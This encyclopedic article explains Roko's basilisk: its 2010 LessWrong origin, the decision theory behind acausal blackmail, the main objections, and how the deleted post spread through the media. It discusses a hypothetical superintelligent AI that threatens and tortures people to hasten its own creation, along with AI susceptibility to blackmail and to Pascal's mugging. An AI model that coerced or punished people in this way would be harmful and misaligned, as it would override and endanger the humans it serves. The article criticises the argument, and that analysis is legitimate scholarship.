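# Roko's basilisk and the image of a punishing superintelligence

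## What Roko's basilisk is and the ideas behind it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI), far more capable than any human and otherwise benevolent, that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. The name also refers to the imagined AI. A user called Roko posted the idea on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. According to the argument, the prospect of punishment would push people living before the AI to build it sooner. The threat can only influence people who have heard of it, so reading the argument would put a reader at risk.

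Most of the argument's first readers rejected it, according to LessWrong's later wiki page on the subject. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a post on the same site, lists this fact first among its corrections because people who write about the affair often leave it out.

### The name

In European legend a basilisk is a reptile that kills with a glance. Roko's readers attached the word to his idea. The fullest account of the naming is *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site whose tone towards LessWrong is hostile. A user called jimrandomh commented under the original post that the idea resembled the deadly image in "BLIT", a story by the British science fiction writer David Langford. For some months people called the post "the Forbidden Post". In February 2011 a user called cousin_it wrote "Roko's basilisk", and others adopted the phrase.

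"BLIT" appeared in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. Its main character, a terrorist named Robbo, stencils a picture known as the Parrot on walls, and people who see it die. Langford wrote in an essay, *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, that the idea came from an account of Gödel's theorem, a famous result about the limits of mathematical proof. The account described the theorem as a logical Trojan horse that crashes the system of proof from inside. He then imagined a picture that would stop the brain by doing the same to its machinery for recognising patterns.

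The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* places the story in a long line of fiction about information that harms whoever takes it in. In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), scientists die of mental overload when they try to absorb an alien's knowledge. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), an interstellar broadcast destroys any mind intelligent enough to understand it. Anthony's version is probably the closest to Roko's, since in both the information harms only those who understand it.

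Roko's argument and the picture in Langford's "BLIT" would both be information hazards, meaning information that can cause harm by being known or spread. The picture kills through a flaw in the brain, whatever the viewer believes, while Roko's argument would harm a reader through the later actions of an AI that does not yet exist. LessWrong's ordinary examples of information hazards include the specifications of dangerous technologies and, for a single person, things that set off an anxiety disorder. The basilisk can also cause harm through anxiety, since someone who loses sleep over it has been harmed even if the argument fails and no such AI ever comes about.

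### LessWrong and its vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, founded the community blog LessWrong in 2009. He had already helped create a research institute whose purpose was to make sure that very powerful AI would be good for humanity. The institute was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2010 and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Any user with a few points of "karma", LessWrong's measure of standing, could publish on the blog, so publication there did not mean that Yudkowsky or the institute endorsed a post.

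Roko wrote for people who already knew the site's vocabulary. In his central sentence, he warns that after "a positive singularity" the "resultant singleton may have precommitted to punish" people who knew about existential risks and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good. The singularity here means an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough to design better AI systems and quickly advance far beyond human ability. A singleton is the single superintelligent AI that results, with no rival able to check it. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a course of action, even if there will be no benefit in following through when the time comes.

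Roko had in mind a singleton based on Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The proposal addresses the problem that people disagree about what is good and are unsure of their own values. An AI with a fixed list of today's values would preserve today's mistakes, and CEV would instead leave room for moral progress. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky was already describing the proposal as obsolete in 2004, though people on LessWrong were still discussing it as a live plan six years later.

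The AI in the thought experiment is the one humanity gets if its builders succeed, not a rebel machine like those in films. Roko meant the post as a criticism of CEV, arguing that nobody should build an AI with that goal if it would threaten the people who had tried to help. An AI that does not exist yet cannot send anyone a threat, so Roko used decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, to get around this problem.

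### The prisoner's dilemma and two theories of choice

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who cannot communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that LessWrong uses to explain the basilisk, the game looks like this:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $10 each | First gets $0, second gets $15 |
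| **First player defects** | First gets $15, second gets $0 | $1 each |

Both players would rather have $10 each than $1 each. But suppose the first player treats the second player's move as already settled. Defecting then pays $15 instead of $10 if the second player cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the second player defects. Defecting pays more either way, so the first player defects. The second player reasons the same way, and they end up with $1 each.

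This conclusion follows from causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular decision theory among specialists. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) puts its rule in plain English as taking the actions one expects to have good physical effects. My move has no physical effect on yours, so a follower of CDT treats your move as fixed and picks the better reply.

The reasoning looks stranger when the other player is an exact copy. Two identical agents in separate rooms, with the same information, will make the same decision. Only two of the four outcomes in the table are then possible, so either both get $10 or both get $1. An agent that follows CDT knows this and still defects. Its choice has no causal effect on its copy's, so it makes the same two comparisons as before and finds defection better in each. One of those comparisons depends on a $15 prize that neither copy can win, because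 winning it would require them to choose differently.

Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory (TDT), holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. An agent that follows TDT against its copy reasons that each will get $10 if their shared procedure outputs "cooperate", but only $1 if it outputs "defect". Both therefore cooperate without communicating.

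Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, yet it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. The paper's theory is a successor to TDT and agrees with it about the copy. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, the newer theory has since replaced TDT.

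The other player need not be a perfect copy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers an opponent whose choice matches the agent's own 80 per cent of the time. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $0 = $8 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $15 = $3.80. The advantage disappears when the match falls to 62.5 per cent. Against an opponent that follows CDT, whose move does not depend on the agent's procedure, the agent defects. This kind of cooperation depends on a real link between the two decisions and on each side knowing about it, not on goodwill. Much of the later argument about the basilisk concerns whether a human and a future AI could have such a link.

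Prediction can supply the link, just as copying can. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

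A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. The average return is $11,000. A follower of TDT takes only the closed box, for an average of $990,000. As with the copy, the justification is that the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the agent's decision procedure has in effect already run inside the predictor before the boxes were filled. A defender of CDT can reply that the game rewards irrational people, and philosophers have argued over this for decades.

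Correlation alone does not count as a link. Yudkowsky gives the example of an imaginary gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, which the gum partly protects against. Gum-chewers die more often, but giving up gum does not remove the gene. A follower of TDT keeps chewing because the gene, unlike Newcomb's predictor, contains no model of anyone's decisions.

Roko's basilisk reverses the roles in Newcomb's problem, so that the human, who lives first, predicts what the later AI will do. If the human predicts accurately enough, an AI that follows TDT might choose to punish because the human foresaw and feared that choice. This is usually called acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the threatener would do, with no contact between them.

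All of this rests on an unfinished theory. *Roko's basilisk* points out that the 2010 paper on TDT postpones the formal statement of its decision algorithm. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) found that the successor theory still needed something like a formal account of logical causality, which would state exactly what depends on the output of a procedure. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist's published referee report, tries to explain why the theory has found so little favour among academic philosophers and why, in the referee's view, it is wrong. The arithmetic of the copy case is simple and unaffected by these problems, but the extension to an AI that no human has ever met is much less secure.

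### How web text reaches a language model

Roko wrote before today's kind of language model existed. Such a model is a large neural network that continues text, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they feed it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the network to better predict the next word or piece of a word. To predict well, it has to learn the regularities in the text, including grammar, facts, and how particular kinds of character talk and act. In midtraining, a shorter stage, developers continue training it to predict text, using data they have selected. In post-training, they turn the text predictor into an assistant, typically with sample conversations and with scores that reward some answers over others.

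Researchers call a character that a language model can simulate, with its own traits and goals, a persona. Examples include the helpful assistant that users meet and a pirate or murderous computer in a story. According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters that the model learned to simulate in pretraining.

A web meme can get into a model without anyone intending it. Developers collect web pages in bulk, including forum threads, articles and jokes about the basilisk, and the model learns to continue text of that sort. It can then explain the basilisk, and it can probably play the part on request. It is much harder to establish whether any of this affects the assistant when nobody has brought the subject up.

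The basilisk raises three questions. The first, for decision theory, is whether the argument works. The second, for history, is how the image of a punishing AI spread from one forum post to newspapers, songs and television. The third is empirical: whether the basilisk's fame affects how language models behave. Refuting Roko would not settle this third question, because a model can learn the image from text that mocks the argument as easily as from text that takes it seriously.

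## The argument of 2010 and the objections to it

### What Roko argued

Roko called his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky soon deleted it, but RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* preserves several long passages. A day earlier Roko had written about how hard it is for altruists to give all they can to reducing existential risk without neglecting the people they love. The new post gave the same altruists something worse to worry about. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

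1. People succeed in building a singleton that pursues CEV.
2. That AI would rather have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
3. Money given in 2010 to reduce existential risk makes the AI's arrival more likely.
4. Some possible donors can work out how the AI will reason, and they would give more if they expected it to punish people who held back.
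5. The AI follows a decision theory such as TDT, so it treats those donors' predictions as depending on its own policy. It therefore commits itself to punishing people who knew about existential risk and did not give all they could.

Roko wrote that the future might be pleasant for everyone who had ignored existential risk and "a living hell" for many of the people trying to reduce it, "say, the least generous half". He added that the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who thought of giving more out of fear.

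The post criticized CEV, and in the comments Roko said he wanted to replace it with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (x-risk is short for existential risk). Many retellings reverse this and present the basilisk as an appeal for money or a case for building the AI. The mistake is understandable because the argument's threat does push people to donate.

He also offered donors a way out. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Roko suggested buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research, because some version of the buyer would then win and pay. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure". It is unclear why the AI would accept this deal, since it would receive nothing in nearly every branch.

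If the AI arrives after a donor has died, it can only punish a simulated copy. *Roko's basilisk* goes too far in saying that this makes the premise meaningless for a reader who does not regard such a copy as the same person. The donor might still be alive when the AI arrives, and people sometimes pay to spare strangers from suffering, so they might pay to spare a copy. But the simulation version does require much more than the version with a living donor, because the AI would have to reconstruct a dead person accurately from information that mostly no longer exists.

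### Alice and Bob

The idea of acausal blackmail was in circulation before Roko's post. Four months earlier, Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, set out a model that Yudkowsky had presented at an SIAI workshop. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. Payment moves 10 units of value from her to him, and exposure costs each of them 100. The baron has four tactics: always stay silent, always tell, tell only if she pays, or tell only if she refuses. He assumes that the countess will foresee his tactic and then do what is best for herself. Only the last tactic makes her pay, so he chooses it and gains 10. The cost of exposure does not deter him, because he expects never to carry out the threat.

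For this to work, the baron must act after the countess, commit himself to a tactic, and have her find the commitment plausible. A future AI automatically meets the first condition, since it acts later than any donor of 2010. The other two are much harder to meet.

The usual illustration of Roko's case replaces the aristocrats with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, an AI that does not exist yet. Alice knows Bob's exact source code. She can see that he will do things she dislikes unless she leaves him a large sum of money, so her knowledge of the code takes the place of a blackmail letter. If Bob follows CDT, Alice can see that he will not bother to punish a past decision, and she keeps her money. If he follows TDT, he can regard her accurate model of him as a copy of his own decision procedure, so his choice of policy also determines what she foresees.

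Suppose, for illustration, that donating lowers Alice's payoff by 10 and raises Bob's by 10. Being punished would lower Alice's payoff by 100, and punishing her would lower Bob's by 1.

| | Alice donates | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob punishes refusal** | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice −100, Bob −1 |
| **Bob never punishes** | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

We assume for now that Bob is certain to exist and always spares donors. If Alice thinks he will punish refusal with probability *p*, she loses 100*p* on average by refusing and 10 by donating, so she donates only if *p* is above 10 per cent. Bob gains 10 from a policy of threatening if Alice yields to threats, and loses 1 if she never does.

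Alice's threshold is harder to reach if Bob may never exist. If she thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of existing, and a 20 per cent chance of punishing her if he does, the chance that he exists and punishes her is 4 per cent. Her expected loss from refusing is then 4, so she keeps her money.

### Would Bob follow through?

The most common objection in 2010 was that Bob has no reason to carry out his threat. By the time he exists, Alice has either donated or not, and nothing he does can change that. If she refused, punishing her leaves him with −1 instead of 0. In a long 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk and noted that CDT makes it precise.

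He did not think this objection was enough. Anyone who rejects CDT's advice to defect against an exact copy has already accepted that a choice can matter because someone else predicts it accurately. A follower of TDT gives up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem for the same reason, and Bob could accept a loss of 1 to punish Alice on similar grounds. The objection is therefore decisive against an AI that follows CDT, but it needs further argument to work against other AIs.

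It is also unclear which decision theory a real AI would follow. An AI that started with CDT might rewrite itself to carry out threats, because it expects that people will later predict its behaviour. But the rewrite could not affect anything that happened before it, so the AI would have no reason to extend the new policy to the donors of 2010.

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, considers the question using reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding good results. Many standard methods score an action only by the rewards that come after it. Casper argues that a system trained this way would take both of Newcomb's boxes if it could see money in both, even though a policy of taking one would have earned it more. Such a system would probably not use resources to carry out a threat whose only possible benefit lay in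 the past. But Casper also describes methods that score a whole episode at once and favour good policies over good single actions, so whether an AI would carry out the threat could depend on how developers train it.

### What Alice can know about Bob

Yudkowsky's 2014 comment puts more weight on how little people know about a future superintelligence. Alice has Bob's source code, but nobody has anything like that for a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail even by trying. In another comment that year, he compared the basilisk to the *Necronomicon*, the book of forbidden knowledge in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, saying that a reader would need to know the monster Cthulhu in some detail before Cthulhu took any interest in the reader's soul.

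*Roko's basilisk* adds that people predict one another by using their own minds as a model, which works because human minds are alike. Someone who tries to simulate a superintelligence this way ends up telling a story based on their own fears.

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, mocked the supposed link between the two sides. In his example, a New Yorker called Tom Carmody imagines Egbert, an evil AI that will torture puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert happens to have simulated a man who imagines exactly this. Tom takes his daydream seriously and buys the books, but even if Egbert exists somewhere, he is acting on a coincidence.

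A defender of the argument could reply that Alice does not need to simulate Bob in detail, because perhaps she can work out in general terms that an AI with his goals would benefit from threats. But Bob would benefit even more if Alice believed the threat and he never carried it out. Yudkowsky compared punishing no one in this situation to defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma.

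So Bob has a reason to punish only if Alice's fear depends on what he will really do. Let *a* be the chance that she donates if he is a genuine punisher, and *b* the chance that she donates if he is bluffing. Punishing then gains him 10(*a* − *b*) in extra donations and loses him 1 × (1 − *a*) in punishments. If Alice cannot tell whether he is bluffing, *a* equals *b*, so punishing brings no extra donations and he can only lose by it. If *a* is 50%, he breaks even when *b* is 45%.

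A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish people, so a policy of punishment could be worthwhile even if it had only a small effect on how people acted beforehand. But it would need to have some effect, and there is no sign of one. The readers of 2010 would have had the same fears whatever policy an AI adopted decades later. This is probably the best objection to the basilisk, because it holds even if timeless decision theory is correct.

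Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of further obstacles to the basilisk but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around the ones he had given. He still concluded that, as far as he knew, the basilisk did not work.

### Refusing to pay

Even if Alice and Bob can read each other's code, Alice can protect herself by being an agent that never gives in to threats. Bob sees this, works out that threatening her would leave him worse off by 1, and does not threaten. In his angry first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky had already called it obvious that agents should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail. Supporters of his decision theory, which people often blame for the basilisk, are the people who most firmly recommend refusing blackmail.

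Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which an agent called Fiona receives a blackmail letter from someone who can predict her. Fiona compares a world in which her decision procedure outputs "pay" with one in which it outputs "refuse". In the second world, the blackmailer would have foreseen her refusal and never sent the letter. Fiona therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* calls this advice insane. Schwarz argues that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should pay. A person who refuses would probably not have been threatened, but that doesn't help once the threat has arrived. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also accepts that agents with a reputation for refusing face fewer threats, but he thinks pride can produce the same reputation. Someone who would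 rather be ruined than submit can follow causal decision theory and still refuse to pay.

This dispute matters less for the basilisk than for ordinary blackmail, because Alice never receives a letter from the future and can only speculate that Bob might punish her. She can agree with Schwarz about the $1 and still ignore Bob.

Refusing is also the right response to some messages that are not quite threats. Casper describes a blackmailer who knows everything and truthfully tells an agent that either it will send $100 or it has a lesion that will harm it later, but not both. Sending the money does not affect the lesion, but a follower of evidential decision theory sends it anyway, because the theory favours the act that would be the best news about one's situation. Donating because generous people seem less likely to be on the AI's list would be a similar mistake.

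In the comments on Armstrong's post, LessWrong users argued about which side can make a binding commitment. One asked what would stop the countess from committing never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins, because the countess gains nothing by committing once she learns that the baron already has. A third replied that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do. If order matters, Alice has the advantage, since she lives before Bob. If it does not, the advantage depends on which of them treats the other's behaviour as fixed. Armstrong assumes that the countess treats the baron's behaviour as fixed, so his model shows only that a countess who reasons this way is open to blackmail.

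*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case closer to an AI that predicts people from old records. A malicious researcher steals a copy of an agent's original source code and uses it to predict how the agent would respond to blackmail. After the theft, but before the researcher decides what to do, the agent can rewrite itself. An agent that follows CDT sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse blackmail, because the researcher will consult the old code. The paper's goal is a theory that would instead support reasoning that the stolen copy will consider the same rewrite and reach the same conclusion, so if the agent decides to refuse, the researcher will predict that it refuses.

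Yudkowsky has also suggested a softer rule than outright refusal. It comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose an even split is fair and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. As *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains, the proposer can then expect just under $5 on average, which is less than the fair share. The rule also lets most deals survive an honest mistake about what is fair.

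Under this rule, both players get nothing about one time in six, so the person who follows it expects about $3.33 instead of the $4 on offer. The *ultimatum game* entry on the Alignment Forum applies a similar idea to a proposer who faces someone demanding $9. If the proposer offers $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, the greedy player gets $4.50 on average, less than the $5 a fair demand would have brought.

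Yudkowsky gave his rule in a discussion of agents that race to commit themselves before their rivals do. He was not discussing the basilisk, but the same method works on Alice's numbers. If she gives in with probability *q*, Bob's expected gain from threatening her is 10*q* − (1 − *q*), or 11*q* − 1. The threat therefore benefits him only if *q* is above 1/11, about 9 per cent.

When there are many readers and Bob can predict each one, he has no reason to threaten those who would refuse. If he must adopt one policy for everybody, he gains by threatening as long as more than one reader in 11 gives in, and one reader's refusal cannot remove his motive. Refusing also does nothing against an AI that punishes as an end in itself. Casper gives the extreme case of a powerful being that destroys any agent using a particular decision theory, and no decision theory does well against every such being.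 Roko's AI is easier to deal with, because it punishes only to make people donate.

### Kind AIs and rival AIs

Roko's AI is supposed to be good, and many readers could not see why a good AI would torture anyone. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He reasoned that if the threat brought the AI into existence one day earlier, it might save more than 150,000 lives while causing great suffering for a smaller number of people.

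Yudkowsky gave a probability of "~0" that a benevolent AI would torture people for not helping. Torture and blackmail go against common human values, and CEV need not aim to save as many lives as possible. A determined utilitarian could answer that a wiser humanity would approve of the threat. That is hard to rule out completely because nobody knows in detail what CEV would contain, but it requires humanity to endorse torturing people who had tried to save it.

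Yudkowsky added that if he had expected some design to behave like this, he would have built a different AI, which is close to what Roko was asking for. Both opposed building an AI that tortures its supporters, but they disagreed about whether CEV would produce one. Yudkowsky later said that he had regarded CEV as a red herring and had worried about the whole class of similar scenarios. The appeal to benevolence doesn't apply to an AI with other goals, so the case against those scenarios has to rest on the objections about knowledge, bluffing and refusal.

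The science fiction writer Charles Stross objected that if the final AI came about through repeated improvements to a simpler one, people alive today would have only a remote connection to it. He compared punishing them to blaming Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. Stross was writing about blame, and Bob cares only about incentives, but a remote connection also weakens Bob's incentive to threaten Alice. If her donation is worth 0.5 to Bob instead of 10, the threat is worthwhile for him only if she gives in more than two-thirds of the time.

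Another objection, which Yudkowsky raised in the original discussion, is that one could just as reasonably postulate an AI opposed to Roko's. *Roko's basilisk* gives the example of AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which torments the last humans because it hates its own existence. Anyone who expected AM would do better to stop AI development than to fund it. If a rival punishes donors with probability *r*, and Alice would also lose 100 from its punishment, she should donate only if *p* is more than 10 percentage points higher than *r*.

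A defender of Roko's argument can fairly say that Bob is more likely than AM, since people are trying to build a benevolent AI and nobody is trying to build AM. But the same people are trying to build an AI that does not torture anyone, so their efforts do not obviously make Bob more likely.

Bob might worry that he was in a simulation. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he could not rule this out, and a more powerful AI might have set up the simulation to see whether he would torture people. Casper argues separately that an AI that believed it was in such a simulation would have a reason to behave as its supposed overseers wanted, but that the belief might not last if the AI never saw any sign of them.

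### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

These doubts compound, because the threat works only if all of its assumptions are true. *Roko's basilisk* lists about a dozen, from the AI's ability to copy a dead person to its acceptance of TDT. If there were only ten, and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten were true would be under 3 per cent, well below the 10 per cent at which Alice gives in.

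A defender can rescue the argument by making the punishment worse. At 3 per cent, Alice should donate if punishment is worse than about 333 on her scale. Roko used very large stakes in a similar way. When a commenter put the probability of Roko's AI below one in a billion, Roko asked why it should be so low and added that even that chance could matter with 10⁵⁰ lives at stake. Later in 2010 he put the chance of harm from such ideas at around 1 in 500. At those odds, punishment has to be 500 times as bad as donating, or 5,000 on Alice's scale, to justify donating.

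The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued along these lines for religious belief. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward, and if not, the believer loses only some time and effort. With an infinite reward, any probability above zero is enough to justify belief. Roko's version has a finite punishment, so probability still matters, and donors gain only the avoidance of that punishment. The resemblance is close enough that a journal article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats thought experiments about the singularity as implicit religion.

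The standard reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish people for believing out of self-interest. The rival-AI objection is a later version of this reply. In 2020 Roko himself compared the basilisk to the wager and said that the basilisk argument fails for the same reason.

Pascal's mugging is a version with finite stakes. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits it to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger demands something small and threatens an astronomically large harm. In the paper's example, the victim is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and the mugger claims to control the universe and threatens to rid it of paperclips. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real may be enough to make the AI comply. On Alice's scale, the punishment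 would have to be worse than 10 trillion at those odds, but a mugger can always name a bigger number.

Yudkowsky presented the mugging as a problem he could not solve, although *Roko's basilisk* cites it as proof that people should ignore such threats. He was sure that he did not want tiny probabilities of vast harm to dominate his decisions, but he could not state a rule that prevented it. One option is to cap how much any outcome can count. With a cap of 1,000, Alice would ignore every threat less likely than 1 per cent. The 2020 paper suggests that an AI might change its own goals so that paying muggers no longer served them. Humans have an easier way out, as *Roko's basilisk* tells its anxious readers, because they do not have to follow any decision theory.

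The basilisk is weaker than the mugging in one respect. A mugger is present and has made a demand, whether or not the victim understands him, while Bob has made no demand and has a motive to punish Alice only if she can predict him well.

### What nobody has proved

Nobody has yet produced a complete formal theory of agents that trade acausally with one another and give blackmailers nothing to gain. Nobody has proved that followers of TDT or its successors would give in to blackmail, either. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky called the policy of refusal obvious but conceded that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT.

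Schwarz explains why the later theory did not simply fill the gap. When Fiona imagines refusing, she has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it may not give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition, so if hers is false, she could conclude both that refusing would prevent the blackmail and that it would not. Yudkowsky and Soares need another way to work out what follows, and they list this as an open problem.

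Blackmail is also hard to define. A shopkeeper who withholds goods unless the customer pays and a blackmailer who threatens to reveal a secret unless the victim pays both make the outcome depend on payment. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, tries to distinguish them by comparing each agent's behavior with a default, meaning what the agent would do if it were not trying to influence anyone. The post tentatively suggests that the default is the course of action that uses fewer of the agent's resources as a means to other ends. By this test, Roko's AI is clearly a blackmailer, since it would punish people only to influence them, but a general theorem would have to handle much less obvious cases.

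Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, propose a research agenda on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with cooperation as the aim. Bargaining theory has produced some more specific results. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* considers several well-known ways to divide the gains from a deal. Each is based on a game between two coalitions, in which each coalition tries to maximise its own benefit minus the other's. Hurting the other side then counts as much as helping one's own, which rewards threats.

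Later work in the same line proposed an alternative called the ROSE value. Under it, giving the players buttons that destroy value does not change what anyone receives, however powerful the buttons are. One critic objected that a baker with a fresh loaf, who can only hand it over or throw it away, would get a cent for it. One reply was that the baker could phone the customer and bargain before baking.

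The ROSE value still had a problem with conditional threats such as Bob's, which take the form "if you do not do this, I will do that". The person who proposed the ROSE value announced a solution, found that it failed, and then reported a different one that provably avoids the problem but still needs a lot of work.

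## How a deleted forum post became famous, 2010 to 2015

### July 2010

Roko was a prolific and respected writer on LessWrong and an intern at SIAI. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk that month. In his post, Roko conceded that readers might doubt whether anyone could take the threat seriously enough to act on it. But he wrote that one person at SIAI had worried about it "to the point of having terrible nightmares" and wished to remain anonymous.

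Yudkowsky answered in the comments. He said that he did not usually talk like this, then wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and told Roko in capitals not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail him in enough detail to give them a motive to do it. He said he was banning the post because it could give people nightmares and could give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them that closely. He doubted that anyone so foolish knew enough for this to happen, and was not sure that he did himself. He ended by explaining to puzzled readers that he was shouting because Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

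Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". That would be reason enough to remove it, he added, even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". He told members to stop discussing the subject and said he would ban any comment on it.

Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly a few months later and said he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Another user protested against the censorship by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a post disappeared, hoping to provoke regulation that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. LessWrong's members took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky, who had just told everyone to ignore blackmail from a future AI, did not give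 in to it.

### The ban and RationalWiki

The ban lasted a little over five years. Members who wanted to raise the subject hinted at it, and moderators occasionally deleted comments from old threads, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". Most of the deleted comments argued against the basilisk, according to *Roko's basilisk*, so the people who were most worried lost access to the refutations.

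A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for the sake of his readers' sanity, and commented, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's reaction. RationalWiki, which regularly mocked LessWrong, was then about the only place on the web that mentioned the affair, and distressed LessWrong readers began emailing its editors for help. The editors responded with a separate article, which has a section for anxious readers. Its suggestions include trying therapy and spending time with other people, talking about subjects unconnected with LessWrong.

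About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and finally discussed the basilisk in public. He tried to rename it "the Babyfucker", but the name did not catch on. RationalWiki's editors complained that he kept calling his opponents' arguments flawed without explaining why.

By this time outside accounts had begun to repeat one another's claims. Rob Bensinger tried to reconstruct how this happened in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as "an argument used" to get people to support certain ideas about AI, or even to donate money, but cited nobody who had used it that way. Other sites repeated the claim. Outer Places said Roko wanted everyone to appease an all-powerful AI, and Business Insider gave the moral as "You better help the robots". Bensinger thought the error was unfair to Yudkowsky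 in particular, because using bad philosophy to extort money is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where somebody else once posted some.

Bensinger presented this chain as a guess, but at least one link is easy to see. On 15 June 2014 a user of the community site MetaFilter published *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which opens by repeating almost word for word RationalWiki's sentences about the "serious psychological distress" of people who had thought about the basilisk.

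### Slate's account and Yudkowsky's

The story reached a general audience on 17 July 2014, when the online magazine *Slate* published David Auerbach's *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. Auerbach began with a mock warning that reading on might commit the reader to an eternity of torment, and compared the basilisk to the cursed videotape in the horror film *The Ring*. He called the AI evil, although Roko's criticism of CEV depended on the AI being good. He explained the threat with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the reader may already be living in the AI's simulation, and a reader who declines to devote a lifetime to building the AI opens a box containing eternal torment.

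Auerbach also wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given "several LessWrong users" nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko had mentioned one person. The plural has some support, because Yudkowsky's deletion notice referred to "at least some readers", but neither man mentioned a breakdown in his surviving words from 2010. Auerbach quoted the angriest lines of Yudkowsky's comment and left out those in which Yudkowsky doubted that anybody knew enough to be in danger. Later writers have relied on Auerbach's version. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a more recent commentary hostile to talk of superintelligence, still cites *Slate* for what Yudkowsky said.

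Auerbach thought that at least some members of LessWrong believed everything the argument required, which made the basilisk "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them, though he named no one. He was more troubled by the rich technologists who were giving money to people with what he called messianic ambitions, and he used the basilisk as evidence that something was wrong with those people. Many critics have read the ban this way. Moderators do not usually delete a post to protect readers from an argument they consider worthless, so the ban looked like proof that LessWrong accepted Roko's conclusion.

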